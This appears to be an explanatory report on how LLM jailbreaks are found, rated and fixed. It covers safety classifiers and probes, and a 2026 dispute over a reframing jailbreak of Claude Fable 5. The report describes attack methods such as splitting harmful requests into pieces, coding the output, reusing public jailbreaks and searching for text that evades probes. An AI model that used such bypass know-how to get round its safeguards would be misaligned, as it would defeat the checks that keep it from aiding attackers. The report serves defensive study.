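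The distinction between an average success rate and a universal jailbreak matters less when almost every attempt succeeds, because there can be few requests that the model reliably refuses. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reported that low-skill attackers succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time in every domain it tested, from CBRN weapons to terrorism. A public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged.

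## How developers block the attacks they find

A developer that has confirmed a jailbreak can retrain the model to refuse it, retrain the classifiers that check requests and answers, or act against the accounts that use it. Classifiers are often the quickest to change, because they are much smaller than the model they protect and replacing one does not affect the model's other behaviour.

### From a confirmed report to a fix

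The developer starts by reproducing the jailbreak on the current version of the service to find out which safeguards failed. In Anthropic's first classifier bounty, one attack appeared to succeed because the software kept sending text to the user after the classifier had flagged it, a fault that retraining the classifier would not have fixed.

Next, the developer makes variants of the attack. A report usually contains one working version, and a classifier trained on that version alone may learn to recognize only an accidental feature of it, such as a distinctive phrase. Red-teamers or automated attackers therefore apply the method to other requests, translate it and combine it with other techniques. The developer trains the classifier on some of the variants and keeps the rest for testing. The training data also needs to include harmless text in the same style. For example, if an attack hides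 a request in computer code, a classifier trained only on malicious examples may start blocking programmers' harmless requests.

Anthropic described how it retrained Claude Fable 5's biology classifier for an August 2026 update, which was meant to make the classifier block less. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the classifier's rules, with comments from experts inside and outside the company. They produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. A fix for a jailbreak can follow the same steps, but the attack keeps working until the new classifier is live. To stop the attack sooner, a developer may block a wide range of requests first and narrow the block later.

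Before releasing a new classifier, the developer has to count the false positives it adds. One way is a shadow deployment, in which the classifier scores real conversations without blocking any. The developer can then see how many it would have blocked and adjust the threshold before it affects users.

After release, the developer watches for new forms of the attack, partly by investigating users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, as Anthropic suggests. It also keeps rerunning old jailbreaks, since a later change can undo an earlier fix.

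### Blocking one technique or its whole class

Suppose an attacker gets a model to answer in code words, and the output classifier misses the harmful content. The developer can train the classifier to recognise those words, but the attacker can then choose others. The attack works because the classifier checks the answer without the request that explains the code. If it checks both together, it has a chance of catching any code that the conversation defines, including new ones.

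The variants that the developer kept out of training help show which kind of fix it has made. If a retrained classifier blocked 99% of the variants it had trained on but only 60% of the others, it would mostly have learned the examples. A good score on both sets suggests a more general fix, but it covers only the variations the developer thought of. Attacks from people whose work was not in the training data are a harder test. Cunningham and colleagues used such attacks to evaluate the probes described below.

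Published block rates often cover a single attack method. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June 2026 blocks one reported method over 99% of the time, but that rate doesn't measure how well it blocks related methods.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic introduced its Constitutional Classifiers in February 2025 and named them after a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. In Anthropic's example, recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. Harmless examples like this matter because a classifier trained only on harmful ones would have little information about which similar content to allow.

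Anthropic then uses Claude to write a large number of prompts and answers for each kind of content. The company also translates these examples into different languages and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. Because the data is synthetic, the company doesn't have to collect real requests about weapons, which are rare and sensitive. Anthropic adds a fixed set of harmless queries from a contractor to reduce false positives, then trains two classifiers on the combined data.

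The input classifier reads the user's request. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop the model partway through, which developers call streaming classification. Without streaming, the user would have to wait for the whole answer before seeing any of it. But a streaming classifier has to judge incomplete text, and by the time an answer becomes recognisably harmful, the user may have read the beginning.

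When testers find a new kind of attack, Anthropic can change the written rules in its constitution, generate new examples and retrain. Writing the rules down makes these repairs faster and the policy easier to inspect.

Anthropic tested the design with 10,000 generated prompts, including some aimed specifically at classifiers. The full set of prompts succeeded 86% of the time against an unguarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers on. The classifiers therefore stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but participants in the public demonstration soon found a universal jailbreak.

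The classifiers increased the amount of computation needed by 23.7%. They also increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. This increase was not statistically significant, and the sample was too small to measure the effect precisely.

### Reading the answer together with the request

Cunningham and colleagues later found two kinds of attack that exploited the separation between the input and output classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, so the input contains no obviously harmful request for its classifier to flag. In an output obfuscation attack, the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer, which sometimes makes sense only when read with the request.

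The researchers replaced the pair of classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first reads the request alone, then reads each new batch of the answer together with everything before it. The existing input classifier worked well in this role without special training. The change helps against both kinds of attack because fragments that look harmless in a request often become recognisable once the model starts putting them together.

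Red-teamers then searched both designs for high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attack methods that work on more than five of the eight test questions. They found 13 in about 695,000 queries to the old design and two in about 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, less than half the rate. Four of the methods that beat the old design were universal, and the testers estimated that these took an average of 27 hours to find. One universal method beat the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find. But the exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the old design, because a larger model had to read every answer.

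### Two stages and a probe

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues' next design used a small classifier to screen every exchange and passed only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Flagged exchanges get a second check instead of a refusal, so the small classifier can be oversensitive without annoying users.

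The small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the large one, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. Compared with running the large classifier on everything, the cost was therefore about:

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

Newer models and more efficient software reduced compute further, so the whole system used 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier. The first stage still accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute because it processed every conversation, so the researchers looked for a replacement that needed less.

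They chose a linear probe, which turns the activations that the model has already computed into a score:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations at one token, *w* and *b* are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. The probe needs very little computing because it reuses activations the model has already computed. The researchers estimate that a probe reading every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate model with four billion parameters would take about eight billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

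Two changes to the training made the probe much better. The first averages its raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word is less likely to block an innocent answer. The second gives most weight to the tokens that the probe rates as most likely to be harmful. This helps because the labels mark whole conversations as harmful or harmless, and many harmful conversations begin innocently. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for rating those openings as harmless. With the new weighting, the probe can give low scores until the harmful part appears, and training heavily penalises confident false alarms in harmless conversations.

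Attacks succeeded against the probe about 1.4% of the time on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming. This was nearly as low as the rate against the larger external classifier, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. The researchers chose the combination's weights using the same data on which they reported the result, which slightly favours the combination, though equal weights did nearly as well.

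Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also argues that probes are harder to fool, since an attacker can control the text more easily than the model's activations. That is plausible for a commercial model whose weights are secret, but someone with the weights could search for text that lowers the probe's score, just as researchers have searched for text that weakens refusals.

The final version, which Anthropic published in January 2026, uses the probe to screen all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to an external classifier. It then combines their raw scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

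| Design | Computing cost (old design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two external classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

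The final system uses over 40 times less computing than the exchange classifier and about 29 times less than the old design. Anthropic estimates that using it to protect Claude Opus 4 would add roughly 1% to the computing needed.

There is weaker evidence that the final system is the most robust. Even if it had the same true rate of vulnerabilities as the two-stage design without a probe, testers would have found one or none in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time. At the old design's rate, the chance would be about 12%. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and payments between some rounds. It is safer to compare the old design with the three newer ones combined, in which testers found eight vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries.

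No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for either two-stage system. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the version without a probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding one. This is good evidence that a universal jailbreak is hard to find, but much weaker evidence that none exists, because the previous version had also passed its bounty.

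### Predicting how well a probe will work

A probe reads the activations of one model, so a developer has to train a new probe for each release. Training takes labelled examples, and until recently developers had no good way to know how many they needed. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 open models from five families, using between 32 and a million labels. Their six tasks included spotting harmful requests inside jailbreaks and prompt injections.

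They measured each probe's error as the chance that it ranks a random harmless example above a random harmful one. An error of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 is perfect. With plenty of labels, the error fell steadily as the model grew:

E(N) = A × N^(−α)

*N* is the number of parameters in billions. For the Qwen2.5 models on a test of telling true statements from false ones, *A* was 0.15 and α was 0.22, so each doubling in size cut the error by about 14%. With a limited number of labels *D*, the error was roughly:

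E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

For the same models, *B* was 3,400. A model with seven billion parameters would have an error of about 0.14 with 10,000 labels and 0.10 with 100,000. More labels would hardly help, because about 0.10 is the lowest error a model of that size can reach. A model with 72 billion parameters would have an error of about 0.08 with 10,000 labels, which is lower than the smaller model could reach with any number.

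Wu and Wei fitted the formulas to the smaller models in a family and predicted the next model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. A safety team could therefore estimate before a release whether a probe is likely to be good enough or needs more labels.

The results do not directly measure how well a probe resists attack. The jailbreak task used 261 fixed wrappers, nearly all of them public templates, and no attacker adapted to the probe. The error is also an average over all possible thresholds, so a probe can have a low error and still perform poorly at the strict threshold a deployed classifier needs in order to block very few harmless requests.

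### The price in blocked harmless requests

Anthropic measured a 0.05% refusal rate for the final system in a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company describes this as an 87% drop from the 2025 system, based on the earlier figure of 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third.

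An average refusal rate over all traffic also doesn't show which users are refused. If 1% of queries concerned biology or chemistry and all the refusals fell on them, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that 5% of those queries were refused. Developers should therefore report false positives separately for the users most likely to encounter them, such as biologists and security researchers.

Anthropic accepted many more false positives for Fable 5. It blocked almost all biology queries when it launched the model in June 2026, so that people in other fields could use it straight away. Anthropic acknowledged that many users complained the model's safeguards were too broad.

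The August update reduced the number of biology-related requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. Users can now get more help interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and learning biology, and healthcare professionals can get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

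Anthropic attributes the change to a classifier that better separates harmless requests from dual-use ones. The company also moved the boundary between allowed and blocked requests so that the model answers more of them. It says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but it published no figure for missed ones alongside the 85%. The benefit to users is therefore much better documented than the effect on security. Repeating the pre-launch tests on the new classifier would show whether the update made biology jailbreaks easier to find.

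### Fallback, account checks and trusted users

Fallback makes a false positive less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer. Anthropic says the weaker model cannot give a malicious user as much help as Fable 5 could. Whether that holds depends on which model is the fallback. Fable 5 originally fell back to Claude Opus 4.8, but by August it fell back to the newer Opus 5. Developers should recheck how much the fallback model could help an attacker each time they upgrade it.

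Developers can also answer a prompt and monitor it instead of blocking it. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes Anthropic as allowing, monitoring or blocking cyber prompts.

Account bans mainly stop people who are still developing a jailbreak. Testers made an average of 114 attempts an hour on Anthropic's final 2026 classifier system, and finding its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours. At that pace, the successful tester would have made over 3,000 attempts, and an ordinary user would probably be banned well before that. A banned attacker can open another account, so bans work better where a new account requires proof of identity or a payment method the developer has not seen before.

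According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and answers for its Fable and Mythos models for at least 30 days because some forms of misuse can be detected only across many requests. Automated systems review the data, and Anthropic then deletes it unless a safety investigation or the law requires keeping it. The rule mainly affected businesses that had arranged for Anthropic to store nothing, because Anthropic already kept conversations on its consumer plans.

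Some of those businesses have legal or contractual reasons not to let a supplier keep their data. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that customers objected. Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control while automated safety monitoring continues. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026 and, in the meantime, offered to go back to storing no data for eligible customers. The classifiers still check those customers' requests as they arrive, but an attack spread over many harmless-looking requests would be harder to spot without stored data.

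Vetted users face looser limits. Anthropic offers its Mythos models only to approved partners, and its verification programme gives life-science professionals more permissive biology safeguards. OpenAI controls its Daybreak tiers for security professionals with identity checks, monitoring, legal attestations and limits on what users may do. It also announced that from September 2026 individual Daybreak accounts would need hardware security keys, physical devices required to log in, so that a stolen password is not enough.

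That precaution matters because anyone who took over an account with access to GPT-5.6-Cyber would have little need for a jailbreak. OpenAI also warns that misaligned behaviour is a greater risk in a model with fewer safeguards, and recommends running the model in isolated environments with limits on which systems it may access.

### Removing hazardous training data

A jailbreak can only bring out abilities that a model has, so developers can limit what it exposes by removing hazardous material from the training data. This is one of the few protections that remain after someone downloads the model.

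*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its open-weight model released in October 2026. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material.

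The two versions differed mainly in the removed data, so comparing them shows the effect of filtering, which doubled the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19%. But the earlier Kimi K3 had failed 66.7%, so filtering cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over that model. Hacking draws on general programming and reasoning skill, which Moonshot was trying to increase, so a model can probably work out much of what the missing material would have taught it.

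Filtering training data may work better in biology, where an answer can depend on specific facts about an organism or procedure that a model could not easily work out. But it would also remove knowledge that doctors and researchers use, and anyone with the model's weights, the missing data and enough computing power can train the material back in.

Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, scored 85.7% on the same test. An attacker who wanted a capable open model for hacking could use that one instead, so the filtering probably did little to reduce what attackers can get.

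### Jailbreaks that stay open

Some developers leave known jailbreaks unfixed. When FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026, the model refused every harmful request that testers made directly. But *Security Stress Test* reports a 100% success rate for a jailbreak that someone had written for the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2 and shared on social media. The testers used the jailbreak unchanged, and they estimate that using it takes about 15 minutes of work.

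Two other methods took the testers 45 and 150 minutes and succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

A regression test before release would have caught the public jailbreak. FAR.AI ran its attacks through DeepSeek's own API, where DeepSeek could still have added a classifier or blocked the jailbreak text. FAR.AI's result therefore reflects DeepSeek's choice of safeguards as well as the difficulty of securing open models.

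A developer that runs its model only on its own servers can replace the model or a classifier for every user at once. Once a developer releases the weights, it can still publish a safer version, but it cannot alter or delete the copies people have already downloaded. An attacker can keep using the old version, and any jailbreak that works on it, indefinitely. Developers can therefore reliably make an open-weight model safer only before they publish the weights.

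### Holding back a release

A closed model is easier to repair, but the developer still has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough for release. Anthropic released Fable 5 behind very broad classifiers and planned to refine them later. The company said that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November, remains available.

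This pause is separate from a six-week delay, although CyberScoop treats them as one decision. The pause covers the release of models that Anthropic has already built but does not think its classifiers can protect well enough from misuse. The delay applies to pretraining the next model, as Lotz (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It is mainly meant to protect the model's weights from theft and improve alignment, and Amodei said that no security incident had prompted it.

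## How serious a jailbreak is, and the Claude Fable 5 dispute

A developer that has confirmed a jailbreak must decide whether to fix it immediately, wait for the next update, or take the model offline. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how to respond to one finding, and most users lost access to Anthropic's two newest models for nearly three weeks. Anthropic then published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. Most public information about the dispute comes from Anthropic or the government, often through unnamed sources.

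### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Mythos 5 was the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and only trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity, had access to it. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that nobody had objected.

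Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another subject, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to sources familiar with Amazon, Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all companies' frontier models.

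It is unclear why Amazon ran the tests. Fortune (2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios' sources said at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, so Amazon's report may not have been the government's only evidence.

The two sides describe 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call that it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, and was given no further details.

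At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that barred it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. Reuters, which saw a copy, reports that Lutnick cited the risk of use by military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries of concern. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) records in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”* that a script he was running lost access at 9:59 p.m.

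The full shutdown may have been intentional. According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

### What Amazon's researchers did

Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She has said Anthropic was not paying her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she describes tests on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code with flaws the researchers had planted. The researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. When they asked it to fix the code instead, it complied.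 They then took several manual steps to turn the answers into scripts for testing the repairs.

Moussouris concluded that this was not a bypass, because defenders need a model that can find a flaw, fix it and check the fix. Still, Fable 5 had refused a task under one description and done much of it under another. Anthropic treats the finding as a minor jailbreak that reached only into the safety margin.

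Anthropic's description of the jailbreak became slightly more serious over time. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published on the night of the shutdown, described a demonstration that identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. On 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris gave a slightly different account in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, saying that the researchers generated test scripts that someone could turn into such code in several stages. It is therefore unclear how much of the exploit the model wrote by itself and how much work remained for a skilled person.

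Anthropic also tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including Anthropic's small, cheap model Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

If those tests are right, the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers almost nothing new. The tests are weaker evidence about the technique itself. Researchers use known and planted flaws because they can check the answers, but weaker models may find such flaws too. Testers would have to try the technique on flaws that weaker models miss to learn whether it could expose Fable 5's rarer abilities. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level capability, but its published comparison covers only the flaws in the report.

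### What officials and outside experts concluded

Anthropic told officials on 12 June that other models could do the same, but the officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. One official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. According to a second-hand report by Coinlive, White House adviser David Sacks argued that getting past Fable's safeguards could expose the attack capabilities of Mythos, which Anthropic itself had called a "cyber weapon". Anthropic was judging the jailbreak by the answers it had produced, while officials were judging it by what the underlying model might do if the jailbreak went further.

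Officials also blamed Anthropic's response. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official accused the company of "recklessness".

Anthropic and the Pentagon had already fallen out over a contract, and officials were uneasy about which foreign organisations could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The government's response is therefore poor evidence of how serious its experts thought the jailbreak was.

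CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that dozens of security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "are not uniquely good" compared with other models they use every day. Moussouris acknowledges that her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's report, so their letter is useful evidence about what other models can do but not about what Amazon found.

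### The new classifier and the government's tests

Anthropic's engineers went to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. (CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives 99.9%, which is higher than Anthropic's own figure.) Anthropic says that when the technique does get through, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

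The classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. Moussouris had predicted this, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she argues that it hurts the organisations that most need help and will never qualify for Mythos. At the relaunch, blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the flaws in Amazon's report, so the new classifier can have done little to limit what an attacker could learn about flaws that easy to find. Any security benefit has to come from harder flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss.

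Accounts of the government's testing differ. Anthropic reports that researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". But a US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had judged Anthropic's first changes not good enough and prompted further fixes. Both accounts may be true, because safeguards can be strong overall and still miss one technique. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* credits CAISI with verifying the 99% figure, but Anthropic does not claim this in its statement.

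### Anthropic's severity scale

Soon after the relaunch, Anthropic published its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had begun developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The five levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it.

Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes and add the scores. Anthropic illustrates this with the Log4Shell flaw of December 2021. Suppose a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell with a single prompt but works on no other flaw, and only a trusted researcher knows the technique.

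| Axis | What it measures | Just before disclosure in 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | High: no other tool can find the flaw | Zero: every scanner detects it |
| Breadth | How many tasks, targets or kinds of attack it works on | Zero: a single vulnerability | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with language models an attack takes | High: one prompt finds the flaw | Not scored |
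| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get the technique | Zero: the researcher keeps it confidential | Not scored |
| Result | | A positive score, which reviewers could raise | CJS-0 |

The last column follows from what we can call the zero rule: if capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0.

The rule also solves a mathematical problem. Risk behaves roughly like a product, because a jailbreak that works on ten times as many targets can do perhaps ten times the damage. Adding scores is a reasonable substitute for multiplying if each score works like a logarithm:

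log(gain × breadth × ease × availability) = log(gain) + log(breadth) + log(ease) + log(availability)

But a sum of scores, unlike a product, can be above zero when one of the scores is zero. Without the zero rule, a widely known jailbreak that takes no effort to use could get a fairly high score even if it revealed only textbook material.

Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They would probably raise it in the 2021 case because the output alone was so dangerous. They can also raise it if no fix is likely soon or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another.

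Anthropic's other examples are at the two ends of the scale. According to Mitchell, CJS-4 applies to a prompt that anyone can find online and that turns off the model's safeguards against many kinds of attack. A database attack of the kind found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

Other companies may adopt something similar. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed rating jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which resemble three of Anthropic's axes. It was still a proposal, so it is too early to say the industry shares one standard.

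### Who scores, and against what

Even established testers have little say in how developers rate their findings. FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release, but Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers contest the severity of findings and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

Anthropic's floor stops a company from overruling a total it dislikes, but the company still chooses the scores that make up the total, and a zero for capability gain settles the rating. Amazon's finding would probably get that zero, based on Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. The comparison may well be right, but Anthropic ran the tests that made the finding look minor after losing its two newest models over it.

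Resilient Cyber suggests that an independent body should own the scale and favours OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance and is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The article's author acknowledges that he is a founding member of that project. Anthropic and Google also have representatives among the founding members, so moving the scale to OWASP would reduce developers' influence but not remove it.

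The zero rule also makes the result depend heavily on which examples the tester collected. If a jailbreak works on both easy and hard flaws but the report contains only easy ones, the jailbreak will look harmless. Reviewers should therefore try it on new, difficult tasks before giving it a zero.

The baseline can also mislead. If two equally capable models are both easy to jailbreak, each company could cite the other's jailbroken model as an existing tool and rate its own jailbreak's severity as zero, even though attackers would lose the capability if both companies fixed their models. A better baseline would count only what other models will do without a jailbreak. Anthropic seems to have used something like this baseline for Amazon's report, since it said that other public models could find the flaws without a bypass.

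Open-weight models are different because nobody can withdraw them. When one catches up, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did with Mythos 5, a lower severity score correctly reflects how urgently Anthropic should act but does not mean the world has become safer.

Resilient Cyber bases its main criticism on experience with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and which Anthropic cites as a model. For years US agencies used CVSS scores to set repair deadlines, although the scores don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed to attackers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced those requirements with a method that gives more weight to context. Anthropic's axes have a similar gap. The same jailbreak matters much more in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot.

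Anthropic does consider active exploitation when it decides how fast to respond. For jailbreaks in the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, it promises to begin deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity. Customers would still have to judge what a jailbreak could do in their own systems. Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, because most never made similar judgments when using CVSS.

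### Could the scale rate CBRN jailbreaks?

Anthropic designed the scale for cyberattacks, and some of it would work poorly for weapons. The breadth measure counts distinct targets and kinds of attack, but someone trying to make a single pathogen needs help with every step of the process. A biological version would have to count the steps a jailbreak covers. Anthropic partly anticipates this, noting that when an attack has several steps, a broader technique is more likely to cover them all.

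Ease of weaponization works even worse as a measure for biological jailbreaks. In a cyberattack, a model can do much of the work between the prompt and the attack. A biological attacker would still face months of laboratory work, so even the most serious biological jailbreaks might score low on this axis. The axis would have to measure only the effort of getting usable instructions, with the laboratory work considered when assessing capability gain.

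Another criterion in the draft is whether a jailbreak helps experts as well as novices. This suits cyberattacks, where unskilled attackers already have plenty of tools, but Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns people with basic technical training. A jailbreak that gave many such people real help with a known weapon should rate near the top, even if a virologist would learn nothing from it.

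Finally, no axis directly measures how much harm a jailbreak could cause. A scale that covered both domains would need one. Otherwise, a jailbreak that helps disable a company's website could get the same rating as one that helps start an epidemic.

### Whether a narrow finding can justify a recall

Taking a model offline prevents only the harm that attackers could not do with something else. The benefit is roughly:

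benefit of a recall = P(someone misuses the technique before a fix) × (harm with the model − harm with other tools)

If the difference in brackets is close to zero, a recall achieves almost nothing, however likely misuse is. But the difference can be large even for a narrow jailbreak. For example, a jailbreak that got a model to reliably find unknown flaws in banking software would unlock only one behaviour, but it could still justify taking the model offline until the developer had fixed it.

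The best argument for the government's decision is that on 12 June officials did not know how broadly the technique worked, and the underlying model was unusually capable. That could justify a short pause while testers found out, but it only weakly justifies the order Lutnick issued, which also covered Mythos 5. Trusted partners already had that model with fewer safeguards, so a gap in Fable 5's safeguards gave no new reason to take it from them. A jailbreak also works equally well for American and foreign criminals, so a restriction based on nationality makes sense only if the aim was to force a shutdown.

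Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases, because every model has them. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials were asking for safeguards nobody could bypass. No developer knows how to build such safeguards. Resilient Cyber also reports that in June of that year Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt.

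Jailbreaks didn't keep other models off the market that summer either. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, although AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI's testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each but failed to break Fable 5. Fable 5 probably had its new classifier by then, so the comparison doesn't show how it would have done in June. A consistent policy would have to consider both how capable a model is and how easily attackers can access that capability.

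On the public evidence, the Amazon finding did not justify a recall lasting nearly three weeks. That judgement rests mainly on tests by Anthropic and on a reviewer Anthropic chose. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests. Those results could change the judgement, especially if testers used the technique to find flaws that weaker models had missed.

The order's legal basis was also disputed. The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) describes the order as an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement by notifying a company directly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls on a specific frontier model. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground" because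 it relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

S&P Global (2026) reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and that the law didn't require one. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statute with clear, transparent rules. Senator Mark Warner, who thinks some models may warrant export restrictions, made much the same demand.

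## Who is told about a jailbreak, and when

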